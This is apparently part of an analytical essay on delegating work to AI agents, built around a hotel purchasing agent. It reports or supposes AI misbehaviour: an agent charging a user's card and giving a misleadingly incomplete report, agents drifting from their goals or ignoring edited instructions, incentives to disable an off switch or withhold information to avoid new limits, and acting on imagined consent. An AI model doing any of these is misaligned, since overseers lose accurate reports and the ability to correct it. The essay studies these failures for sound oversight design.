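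Two parties can agree and still both be badly informed. Suppose the agent knows whether the fish will arrive on Friday or Saturday, and the manager knows which of those days the banquet is on. Neither knows the other's fact and both think either day equally likely, so each puts the chance of the fish arriving on the right day at 50%. They already agree, so repeating their estimates would teach them nothing, although the two facts together settle the question. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that parties who nearly agree are also near the truth if their information is substitutable, meaning that each extra piece helps less the more they already have. The banquet facts aren't substitutable, because each is useless without the other. If an agent reports only its conclusions and its confidence, the manager can therefore fully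 agree with it when it is wrong.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior and asks how much communication people and AI systems need. There are N parties and M objectives, and each objective has a score f between 0 and 1 that depends on which of D possible states the world is in. The parties agree if, for every objective and every pair of parties i and k,

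P( |E_i[f] − E_k[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

where E_i[f] is the score that party i expects after the conversation. The distance between two parties' priors is ν, which is zero if they are the same. Everyone reasons perfectly, messages arrive intact, and all parties know which states each of the others can tell apart. Under these favourable conditions, Nayebi proves three lower bounds on the number of bits that the hardest cases require, up to a constant factor:

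| Kind of conversation | Bits needed in the hardest cases |
|---|---|
| Any | M × N² × log(1/ε) |
| Leaves the parties' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | M × N² × (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Builds a common prior first, and each bit shifts the evidence by a limited factor | M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The general bound is no obstacle for one manager and one agent. With five objectives and ε at 0.01, it comes to about 130 bits times an unknown constant. The bound grows faster with extra objectives than with extra precision. Going from five objectives to 50 multiplies it by ten, while making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles it.

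The number of states is a more serious problem. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion states, so with ν at 0.1 the term Dν alone exceeds 100 million. Aaronson's result has no such term because his parties start from a common prior. This suggests that a principal and an agent who share their basic assumptions can keep up with each other with little communication, and that it is worth spending time on those assumptions before the work starts.

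Nayebi also proves that perfect reasoners will always reach agreement eventually. For reasoners with limited computing power, his upper limit on the time needed grows exponentially with D. In one example with two parties and a single objective, the limit exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This limit is for a particular method, so agreement may take less time. But he also proves that rare states can make exponential time unavoidable for methods that rely on sampling.

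He concludes that people should seek agreement with AI systems on a small set of objectives and concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety. That is sensible advice, though the bounds support it only indirectly. They show that some problems are hard even for ideal parties and would be at least as hard for real ones, but they don't show that buying food for a hotel is one of those problems.

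### What the agent's summary can hide

The manager learns most of the facts from the agent's summary. Long and Chilton describe an agent that is booking a flight when it finds that the company's payment account has expired. It treats permission to book the flight as permission to choose how to pay, so it uses the user's own saved card. It then reports, "Your flight is booked. All set." The report is true, but it omits that the user paid.

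A better summary compares the result with the request. Long and Chilton suggest telling the user that the flight costs $350 and arrives half an hour after the requested deadline, and offering to look for an earlier one. But an agent that never questioned Monday's guest forecast may still not list it as an assumption. A weekly report of missteps will also leave out any mistakes that the agent took for successes.

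People can also stop noticing exceptions once they become routine. A user may allow the agent to charge a personal card "this time", then accept the same suggestion on later trips until it is the normal way to pay. Long and Chilton propose that the agent ask whether to switch back once the company account works again. After several good bookings, someone who used to read the whole itinerary may also start checking only the summary.

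Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should produce some of the summary. It can use the log to list the accounts charged, the money committed, the people contacted and the temporary permissions still in force. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the original record unaltered and deriving shorter versions from it, because nobody can recover what a rewrite has removed. It also requires evidence from an independent observation before a task counts as complete, so a worker's own report isn't enough.

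The manager can also compare the summary with the 20 random orders examined each morning. These orders would probably reveal a substitute product that the agent bought in many orders and left out of the summary, but would usually miss a single charge to the wrong account. A list of accounts taken from the log would show that charge every time.

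## What a shared goal contributes when no one can supervise every step

A shared goal is an aim that both parties pursue and that guides the agent where no instruction applies. For example, a hotel's agent might buy food for 120 guests whose booking has been cancelled, because no instruction covers the case. The manager can see the purchase in the log, but only after the hotel has bought the food. The agent could have avoided this without a call from the manager if it had seen the cancellation in the booking system and realized the food was no longer needed. A shared goal works at the agent's speed and takes up none of the manager's time, but how far the manager can rely on it depends on exactly what the two share.

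### Four meanings of a shared goal

| Meaning | In the hotel | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same stated objective | Both work from the sentence "keep every kitchen stocked at the lowest cost" | The sentence leaves out waste, which the manager also cares about |
| The same underlying preferences | The agent ranks outcomes as the manager does, even those nobody has mentioned | The agent has learned the ranking wrongly, or the manager's preferences have changed |
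| A joint intention | Both intend to supply the hotels together, and each owes the other any news that affects this | One of them keeps the news to itself |
| The aim of serving whatever the principal wants | The agent treats the manager's wishes as something to find out | The agent becomes too sure that it knows them, or starts to shape them |

An agent may want little waste because its manager does, or it may simply have the same preference. The two kinds of agent behave alike until the manager drops that aim, and then only the first kind drops it too.

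A stated objective always leaves gaps. Chin and colleagues define a goal as a set of desired states of the world, and point out that people's goals can be vague or unstated. An agent could meet the stated objective of stocking kitchens at the lowest cost by filling the freezers with cheap fish that nobody will eat.

Giving the agent the manager's preferences may not close these gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that using preferences as the target assumes they are complete, don't change and don't depend on context. People often construct a preference from their reasons and values only when they face a choice, so the manager may have no settled view on whether waste or shortages are worse until a kitchen runs out of bread.

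Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with the standards of a social role, and they think the people affected should negotiate those standards. For instance, a good purchasing officer doesn't accept gifts from suppliers, whatever a particular manager wants. An agent can learn such standards before it starts work, and they change more slowly than one person's wishes. But they are general, so the agent can't work out from them how this manager would weigh having enough bread against waste.

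### What partners in a joint activity owe each other

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential 1992 account of what he calls shared cooperative activity. In such activity, the partners respond to each other's intentions and actions, are committed to the joint activity, and are ready to help each other do their parts. Their detailed plans must also mesh, which means that all the plans can succeed together. Two people who both intend to paint a house don't share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple.

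Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds a shared intention from five parts, with a joint trip to Boston as the example:

1. Each person intends that they travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way.
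4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, only as long as the other does.
5. Both are in a position to know all this.

The travellers may have different reasons for going, but each intends for both of them to arrive. If one needs help with the luggage, the other therefore has a reason to give it.

Meshing its plans with people's matters for a fast agent because people's plans are usually incomplete. For example, a chef decides in the afternoon to serve a buffet but leaves the quantities open, and the agent fills them in overnight. If the agent only follows its own instructions, it may order whole salmon when the chef needs fillets. An agent that tries to fit its plan to the chef's will check the menu before ordering.

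In his account, Bratman explains how partners coordinate but says less about what they must tell each other. In *On Acting Together*, the computer scientists Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) address that question with the example of a two-car convoy, in which the first driver leads until the second knows the way home. If each has only a private intention to do this, the leader may realise that he is lost and speed off, leaving the other puzzled. Even if neither driver would do that, the convoy can still break up. If the second driver pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the other now knows the way and carry on alone.

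Their remedy is a joint commitment. While it lasts, each partner must be in one of three states with regard to the goal:

- The partner still wants to achieve the goal and doesn't believe that they have achieved it.
- The partner believes that they have achieved it, and wants to make this mutually believed.
- The partner believes that it is impossible, and wants to make that mutually believed.

A belief is mutual when both parties hold it, both believe that the other holds it, and so on. The commitment ends only when both mutually believe that the goal has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that the original reason for it no longer applies. A party that privately learns that the goal has been achieved or is impossible therefore has to tell the other.

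This duty makes silence informative. Suppose the hotel's plans change on one night in ten and the manager reports 80% of the changes. If the agent hears nothing, the chance that the plans still stand is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98%. If the manager never reported changes, it would be 90%. The duty isn't a burden for the agent either, since it concerns the joint goal and not each of the 16,800 actions in a night.

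Whether the manager must report the cancelled conference depends on how the pair describe their goal. If they are committed to feeding the conference guests, the cancellation makes that impossible and the manager has to say so. If they are committed to buying food for 300 people, they can still do it, but they no longer have a reason to. Under the 1990 definition, the commitment then lasts until both parties believe that the reason no longer holds, but neither is required to tell the other. A company that adopts the rule should add a requirement to report this.

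Levesque and colleagues also assume that the partners can always get a message through and that a partner who judges a goal impossible never revises that judgment. An agent that can't reach the manager at 3 a.m. has to follow its standing instruction for when nobody answers.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a joint commitment binds the parties more tightly, so that nobody can change or leave it without the others' agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people find this implausible even between human partners. It would be dangerous between a principal and an agent, because the principal must be able to cancel the work without the agent's consent. The 1990 definition can allow such cancellation if the stated reason for the goal is that the principal still wants it. The commitment then ends once the principal has told the agent to stop.

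### Whether an AI can hold a joint intention

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that AI systems can't share an intention with a person. In their view, each partner must recognise the other as a conscious subject who understands the joint activity and can give and respond to reasons. A playwright can rely on an actor to understand parts of the play that the playwright doesn't, but an AI that recites the script has no understanding to rely on, however well it performs.

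In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby (2025) accept that even advanced systems don't meet the usual conditions for a partner in social interaction. But they consider those conditions far too demanding, and they propose a category of minimal joint actions for cases where interacting with a machine is more than using a tool.

Bratman's account is less restrictive than Zhang and Varshney's. He offers sufficient conditions for acting together, but allows that other psychological mechanisms could also make it possible. He also denies that partners need obligations to each other. Members of a string quartet can play together because their intentions interlock, even if each insists that they owe the others nothing. This suggests looking at whether an AI agent fits its plans to other people's and keeps doing so when those plans change, though it doesn't show that the agent has intentions.

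The hotel can test that without settling the dispute about consciousness. It can plant a cancellation in the booking system and see whether the agent adjusts its orders and tells the manager. But if the agent never tells the manager, the company can't hold it responsible. Zhang and Varshney also note that philosophers have mostly studied joint action between equals. A principal has authority over an agent, so theories of partnership fit the relationship only in part.

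### Commander's intent as a practical model

Armies have long relied on subordinates who must act before they can ask for instructions. Along with their tasks, these subordinates usually receive the commander's intent, a short statement of why the commander wants an operation and what the situation should be when it ends. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when the tasks stop making sense.

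Suppose a platoon has orders to hold a bridge, and the intent is to keep the enemy from crossing the river before dark. The platoon then finds enemy soldiers wading across two kilometres upstream. Staying at the bridge would follow the order but fail to stop the crossing. A platoon leader who knows the intent can move some soldiers upstream at once and report the change afterwards.

For the purchasing agent, an intent might read: "Every guest should eat well tomorrow, and we should throw away as little as possible. Running out of bread is worse than having some left over." This gives the purpose, the desired result and one ranking for when the two aims conflict. The agent could have used it to decide what to do about the conference. Written limits on what the agent may spend or sign still apply, because the intent guides choices within the agent's authority and doesn't extend that authority.

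The weakness of this method is that a subordinate can misread the intent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence, which is acceptable, from one that acts on a misreading of the intent. To an observer, both have departed from their orders, and the paper finds no standard test that tells them apart. It also cites benchmarks in which agents with high overall success rates adapted slowly or recovered poorly after the user changed the objective partway through.

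Soldiers reduce the risk by training together and explaining their plans back to the commander, much as the hotel's agent restates an update to the manager. Whenever the agent departs from a specific instruction, it could also record which new fact prompted the change and which part of the intent it serves. The manager would then have a short list of departures to check in the morning.

### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

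Commander's intent depends on the principal being able to write the purpose down. An assistance game models a person who knows what they want but can't state it fully. A person and a machine play on the same side, and the person's preferences determine the score for both. The machine doesn't know those preferences, so it has to learn about them from what the person says and does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced this model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

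Later that year, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used it in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can carry out an action immediately, bypassing the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which scores zero. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

Let U be the action's value to the person, and π(U) the chance that the person lets an action of that value go ahead. Writing E for the average over everything the machine considers possible, its gain from waiting is

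Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The last term is the value of the machine's better option between acting at once and switching itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) specifies where the machine's uncertainty comes from. Chance sets the value of the action at the start, and the person knows that value, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The values are then

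acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

deferring to a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The judge allows every good action and stops every bad one, so deferring to the judge gains 4. Deferring is worthwhile as long as the loss from waiting is less than 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person judges perfectly and waiting does no harm, a machine never does worse by deferring to that person. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine has any doubt about whether the action is good or bad, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good. The gain comes from what the person's decision reveals about the action's value. If the person pressed the off switch at random, the machine would learn nothing and would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

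### What a fallible judge does to that reason

Let g be the share of good actions that the judge approves and m the share of bad actions that the judge misses. In the example, deferring is now worth

6g − 4m

If the judge approves every good action but misses 86% of bad ones, about the share that testers missed in Anthropic's study, deferring is worth 2.56, only 0.56 more than acting at once. If each minute of waiting reduces that value by 0.1, the agent should wait up to 40 minutes for a perfect judge but less than six for this one. If this judge also refused more than about 9% of good actions, the agent would do better to act at once even if waiting had no downside.

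Giving the judge better information therefore also gives the agent more reason to wait. With the error rates Hossain and colleagues measured, deferring would be worth about 3.3 when volunteers saw only an approval prompt and 4.2 when they saw a statement of the action's consequences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference can be the wrong choice. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't give a toddler passenger an off switch. To study less extreme cases, they model a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this kind of model because people also make systematic errors. The testers missed planted commands that were clearly dangerous, which supports the objection.

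An agent that calculated in this way would bypass a poor reviewer for the principal's own good. The principal would struggle to tell it from an agent that had misjudged the reviewer. The off-switch game therefore gives a company a reason to improve its reviewers, but it doesn't justify letting the agent decide whether their judgement counts.

### An agent that is sure stops deferring

The gain from deferring shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. In the example, if the chance that the action is good rises to 99%, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. Deferring is then worse than acting if the delay loses more than 0.1. Even if the delay loses nothing, deferring is worse if the judge catches every bad action but refuses slightly more than 1% of the good ones. If the agent is completely certain, it has a reason to bypass review unless the judge is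 perfect.

The agent may be overconfident. Suppose it is 99% sure that each action is good, but only 60% of them are. It then estimates the gain from deferring at 0.1 when the real gain is 4, so it skips the review that would have helped it most.

Whether an agent has reason to consult a person depends on how certain it is about the value of an action, which depends on facts as well as on the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences can still make a disastrous choice if it lacks a fact the person has. An agent that knows exactly how the manager feels about waste may not know about the cancelled conference. As long as it allows for such gaps in its knowledge, it has a reason to consult the manager.

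Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

The game also covers a single decision in which the person's response is the machine's only source of information. If the machine has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. A purchasing agent that can read the manager's old emails has such a source.

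All of this describes an ideal reasoner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that analyses based on expected utility are of limited use for predicting how AI systems will behave. A language model may defer because its training rewarded asking, or fail to defer even when it is uncertain. The game helps explain what would make deference reasonable, but a company still has to test whether its agent defers.

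### Goals that change under the agent's influence

People's preferences change, but the off-switch game treats them as fixed. An agent that serves whatever a person wants can also succeed by making those wants easier to satisfy. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems which optimise for human intentions will tend to reshape them. The AI's recommendations remove some options from consideration, the person chooses among the rest, and the AI learns from those choices. This can happen without the AI seeking power or deceiving anyone.

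In the hotel, the agent might keep suggesting the three fish dishes that are easiest to supply. After a year the manager may ask for them unprompted, which would give the agent good evidence that it was serving the manager's wishes.

Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who repeatedly take an AI's recommendations. When the AI could affect people's values, it drastically changed their goals, even though its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than others. They suggest a fixed limit on an AI's influence over values, and they want developers to treat preserving people's ability to shape their own future as a separate objective.

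The simulations are simple and the argument is mainly about superhuman systems, so neither is evidence that purchasing agents do this today. The argument still weakens the case for judging an agent by whether its principal is satisfied. A manager who writes down the hotel's aims before looking at the agent's proposals can later compare what they want with that record.

### Goal drift in long runs

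An agent can also depart over time from the goal it received, even while the principal's goal stays the same. This is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm, where cutting emissions and making profits required buying different shares. In the hardest tests, the agent's main goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached that size and switch back, while receiving emails and news stories favoring profit.

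One score is the difference between the proportion of available money that the agent put into the right shares and the proportion in an undisturbed run. If these are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, in which the agent keeps shares it should have sold.

All four models drifted to some degree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift in its purchases across 240 runs with a goal switch, though it sometimes failed to sell old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. The models generally drifted more through inaction than through action.

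Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the earlier steps with meaningless filler of the same length, most models drifted much less, so the length of the history didn't explain the drift. When they kept the earlier messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

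Newer models resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models released up to late 2025, which kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But several of them continued to drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. This matters for companies that let a new agent continue from an old agent's log, though each experiment used only ten runs per model and newer models may do better.

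In one version, the newer models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they already had. The hotel's agent might similarly buy less food once the owners decide to reduce waste, but leave last month's standing orders in place. People who update an agent's goal should therefore also tell it what it has to undo.

Menon and colleagues also reversed a model's goal halfway through by editing its original instructions without telling it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B consistently kept to the old goal. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new one. A manager who edits an agent's instructions without telling it therefore can't assume that it has noticed the change.

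Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction. The manager wants an agent that ignores a supplier's pleas to spend more but changes course as soon as the manager asks. Testing for one of these behaviors doesn't show whether the agent has the other. Qwen3-235B followed its original instructions fairly well when a user message directly contradicted them, but it still drifted in several other tests.

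One easy check for drift is to ask the agent what its goal is. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal at the end. But Menon and colleagues found models that identified the right goal and failed to pursue it, so the manager also needs to compare the agent's orders with the goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible, so checking orders one at a time may reveal little.

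Some long runs fail more abruptly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents managed a simulated vending-machine business over runs that could exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failure and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the agent's working memory filling up.

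Agents on long tasks compress their history to save space, and the software that does this keeps what seems relevant to the task. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the software can drop a safety constraint that hasn't come up since the start, and the agent then breaks the constraint because it is no longer in memory. An instruction never to buy shellfish from a certain supplier could vanish this way after weeks of ordering beef. The cap on stock would still apply, because the ordering system enforces it whatever the agent remembers.

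## Agreements on what the agent may decide alone

The cap on stock is one term of a mandate, an agreed statement of what the agent may decide alone, what it must refer to a person, and when the two sides review the terms. A goal, such as "waste less food", gives the agent something to aim for but leaves open what it may do to get there. A command, such as "cancel tonight's salmon", settles one action. A mandate includes terms such as "you may cancel any order under $500 until noon", which the manager can write at a human pace for the agent to apply all night.

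The agent that paid for a flight with its user's own card had a clear goal but misread its mandate.

### A draft for the purchasing agent

A short mandate for the hotel's agent might read like this:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent buys food, linen and cleaning supplies between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. It has no authority to do anything else. |
| Limits | It spends at most $2,000 an order and $30,000 a night, uses approved suppliers and stays under the cap on stock. |
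| Matters to refer | It telephones the manager before a first order from a new supplier or a contract without a right to cancel. If nobody answers, it skips the order. |
| Duties to report | By 8 a.m. it lists its spending, the orders it skipped and the assumptions behind its quantities. It reports at once if it can't keep to a term. |
| Expiry and renegotiation | The mandate ends after 90 days unless the manager renews it. The agent may propose changes, but only the manager can approve them, in writing and in office hours. |

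The office-hours rule reflects an idea from Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT. He proposes an "Agent Charter" that also specifies which of a person's interests the agent represents, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. In his example, a finance chief wants to question assumptions before an earnings call, but at midnight just wants to be rid of 17 open decisions. An agent told to clear the queue serves the second interest at the expense of the first. Schrage's proposal is theoretical, but a ban on midnight amendments is easy to try.

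Suppose that at 11 p.m. an approved wholesaler offers 12% off tonight's orders in return for the hotels' guest forecasts for the next three months. The orders are within every limit, and no term of the agreement mentions information. But a wholesaler that knows when the hotels will be full can raise its prices on those dates. The scope clause helps, because trading forecasts isn't buying supplies, so the agent should decline and report the offer. However, the clause doesn't fully separate buying supplies from sharing information, since ordering 300 breakfasts for Friday also reveals how many guests are coming.

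The approved bakery has a fire at 2 a.m. Another bakery, new to the hotel, can deliver the morning's bread for $180. The agent phones for approval, but nobody answers, so it skips the order as the mandate requires. The guests get no bread, though the manager would almost certainly have agreed to the order. The mandate is clear, so the remedy is to change its terms, for instance by allowing one emergency order of up to $300 when an approved supplier fails.

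### Why no mandate covers every case

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions for AI systems with contracts between people, which are nearly always incomplete. People can't foresee everything, and thinking through and writing down each possibility takes time. Some terms would depend on facts that nobody could verify. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

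A clause is worth writing only if the chance of needing it, times the loss it would prevent, exceeds the cost of drafting it. If a problem has a 1% chance of arising during the 90 days and would cost $1,000, a clause saves $10 on average, so the manager shouldn't spend an hour on it. But if there are 200 unrelated problems of this kind, there is an 87% chance that at least one will arise, so the manager can be right to leave out all 200 clauses and still expect a surprise.

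Even a contract that looks complete can miss what the parties meant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise makes no exception for a hurricane that destroys the crop, or for rotten peas.

Human contracts work even though they are incomplete, because courts and customs supply the missing terms. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that nobody mentioned, since breaking it could bring a bill, a bad reputation or shame. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that programmers could list all the norms, because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, the vase may not matter, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to predict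 whether a community would condemn an action, and to count that against taking it.

Language models have since learned much about human customs from text. The hotel's agent could probably work out that a loyal purchasing officer wouldn't sell the forecasts, but the hotel would have to test whether the agent gives that knowledge enough weight when offered a 12% discount.

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. The manager has formal authority over anything the mandate omits. But the agent has most of the overnight information and writes the morning report, so it may hold much of the real authority. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a strategic AI that expects new instructions might withhold information to keep the old ones. They call such systems speculative, but the possibility is still a reason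 to have ordinary software, rather than the agent, compile the parts of the report that could lead the manager to tighten a limit.

Measuring performance can also distort a mandate. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't measure. If the manager renews the mandate only when the cost per guest falls, the arrangement will reward buying cheap food, and no term in the draft protects quality.

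### What principal and agent owe each other

When the written terms run out, the parties depend on more general duties. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, call these the Basic Compact. It is a usually unspoken agreement to do what coordination requires:

- Each party gives up some of its own short-term aims for the sake of the joint work.
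- Each tries to be predictable.
- Each acknowledges signals and shows how it has understood them.
- Each looks out for misunderstandings and repairs them.
- Anyone who intends to drop out tells the others.

The duty to tell others before leaving resembles the rule for joint intentions, but the compact applies throughout the work, and the parties have to keep renewing it. It also binds the manager, who breaks it by changing the menu without telling the agent, just as an agent breaks it by hiding a skipped order.

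Klein and colleagues illustrate a breach with a flight simulator study. Pilots had programmed altitude limits for their approach when air traffic control moved them to a parallel runway. When they entered the new runway into the flight computer, it deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 couldn't recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

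A human co-pilot would have known that changing the runway didn't change the altitudes. Amending an agent's mandate can likewise change terms that the manager meant to keep. If the manager replaces the list of suppliers, the agent should report which other terms it now considers changed, and the software should keep every term the manager didn't edit.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into such a compact. At best, they imagined, future agents might take part as a young child does, literally and with little sense of nuance. A navigation service of the time could find the shortest route but not the least confusing one, which depends on what the traveller already knows. Current agents can handle that request, so the comparison to a child is out of date. But they still don't reliably keep the compact, as when the agent that renamed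 itself "Alex Turner" never told anyone it was stuck.

### Which decisions are worth delegating

A mandate also needs a basis for choosing which decisions go into it. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study a principal who is unsure what an agent believes and wants. In the simplest case, the two have the same values and face the same decisions, and only their beliefs differ. The principal expects to do at least as well by delegating on every possible decision if and only if the principal totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that for any quantity X and any threshold t,

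E_p[ X | E_a(X) ≥ t ] ≥ t

where E_a(X) is the agent's estimate of X and E_p is the principal's expectation. On learning that the agent expects at least t, the principal must expect at least t too. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved this result in 2021.

A small failure of trust shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the agent must choose between a certain saving of $90 and a deal that it estimates will save either $50 or $100. The manager believes that when the agent estimates $100, the deal really saves $80 on average. The agent takes the deal whenever it estimates $100, and the manager then expects to save $10 less than the certain option would, so the manager would rather not delegate this choice.

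If values may differ as well, the requirement is close to perfect alignment. The agent must prefer one action to another whenever the principal would, if the principal knew exactly what the agent believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove this for agents that know their own beliefs and values, given a rich enough set of possible actions. A single disagreement violates the requirement, because it creates a choice that the principal would do better not to delegate. For example, an agent that cares slightly too much about price will in some cases buy the wrong towels when two options are close.

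Under the theorem, this is a failure even if the loss is two cents. The theorem therefore rules out confidence that delegating is worthwhile on every decision, but delegating could still be worthwhile on average or for particular kinds of decision. In one example, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The agent puts the chance at 60% on days when it is certain to rain and at 40% on days when it is certain not to. These estimates are far too cautious, so at a price of 90 cents the agent refuses a bet that would win. But delegating is no worse than the principal's own choice at any price, and it is better at prices between 40 and 60 cents.

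For everyday use, the comparison comes down to expected loss. The figures below are invented, and the agent's errors include those it makes because it cares too much about price:

| Decision | Manager's error rate | Agent's error rate | Average cost of an error | Expected loss (manager) | Expected loss (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine order | 6% | 4% | $20 | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| One-year contract | 5% | 8% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,600 |

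The same agent, with the same flawed values, should place the orders and leave the contracts to the manager.

An agent may also have options that its principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In their example, Alice can choose among three gambles, and Bob can choose among the same three plus two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values and choose in the same way, but Alice averages 0.67 per gamble and Bob averages 1.90. Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob kept 1.00 each time. Reach can also do harm, since an agent with more options can end up in a worse situation.

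All of these comparisons use the principal's own beliefs. A manager who overrates the agent will delegate too much and still count as rational by this standard, so the error rates should come from checked samples of work. The theorems also assume that both sides are ideal reasoners. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems built on neural networks often aren't, and expect the problem to be harder with them.

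### Approximating what everyone would accept

The hotel's purchases also affect suppliers, cooks and guests, who had no part in the mandate. Contractualism is the view that a decision is right if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. Asking them takes far longer than the three seconds between the agent's actions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose that an AI should approximate the agreement these people would reach, using more effort only where the extra accuracy is worth it. Negotiation between real people takes the most effort. Simulating the negotiation takes less, and following a fixed rule based on earlier agreements takes the least.

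One version of their proposal chooses the method m that maximises

E[ Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m) ]

where Δu is what each of the N parties gains compared with having no agreement, and C(m) is the cost of the method. Multiplying the gains favours balanced outcomes. Gains of 4 and 4 give 16, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9. Suppose a simulated negotiation finds the balanced outcome at a cost of 3, and a fixed rule gives the lopsided one at a cost of 1. The simulation wins by 13 to 8. If it cost 10, the rule would win by 8 to 6.

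The formula has a technical flaw because its result depends on the units. Halving the size of the units doubles every gain and cost, so the last comparison becomes 44 for the simulation and 34 for the rule, which changes the winner. Someone has to choose the units first, and the formula includes no method for choosing them.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, is out of reach. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. They gave four models different instructions on how to reason. Models that followed rules used little computation but did badly on these cases. Simulated bargaining was almost always right but used the most computation. Letting the model choose between the two methods was in between on both accuracy and computation.

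Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, using the same contractualist ideal that the bargaining instructions describe. The test therefore shows that models can carry out this kind of reasoning and save effort on easy cases, but it can't show that opening the file is right.

Their most persuasive example involves real consent. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbour affected by a New Year's party has agreed to it, so an exception makes sense. In the case of the protected file, nobody asked the owner. An agent that acts on imagined consent is prone to the most common error of Anthropic's automated reviewer, which was inferring approval the user hadn't given. Simulating agreement is safer when the agent uses it to interpret vague terms, such as what counts as ordinary dealing with a wholesaler. If the agent could also use it to override explicit limits, the manager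 could no longer rely on them.

### A standing mandate that one side writes

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, takes a similar position on limits. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The spec is meant for cases that instructions don't cover, so it works as a standing mandate for every GPT model.

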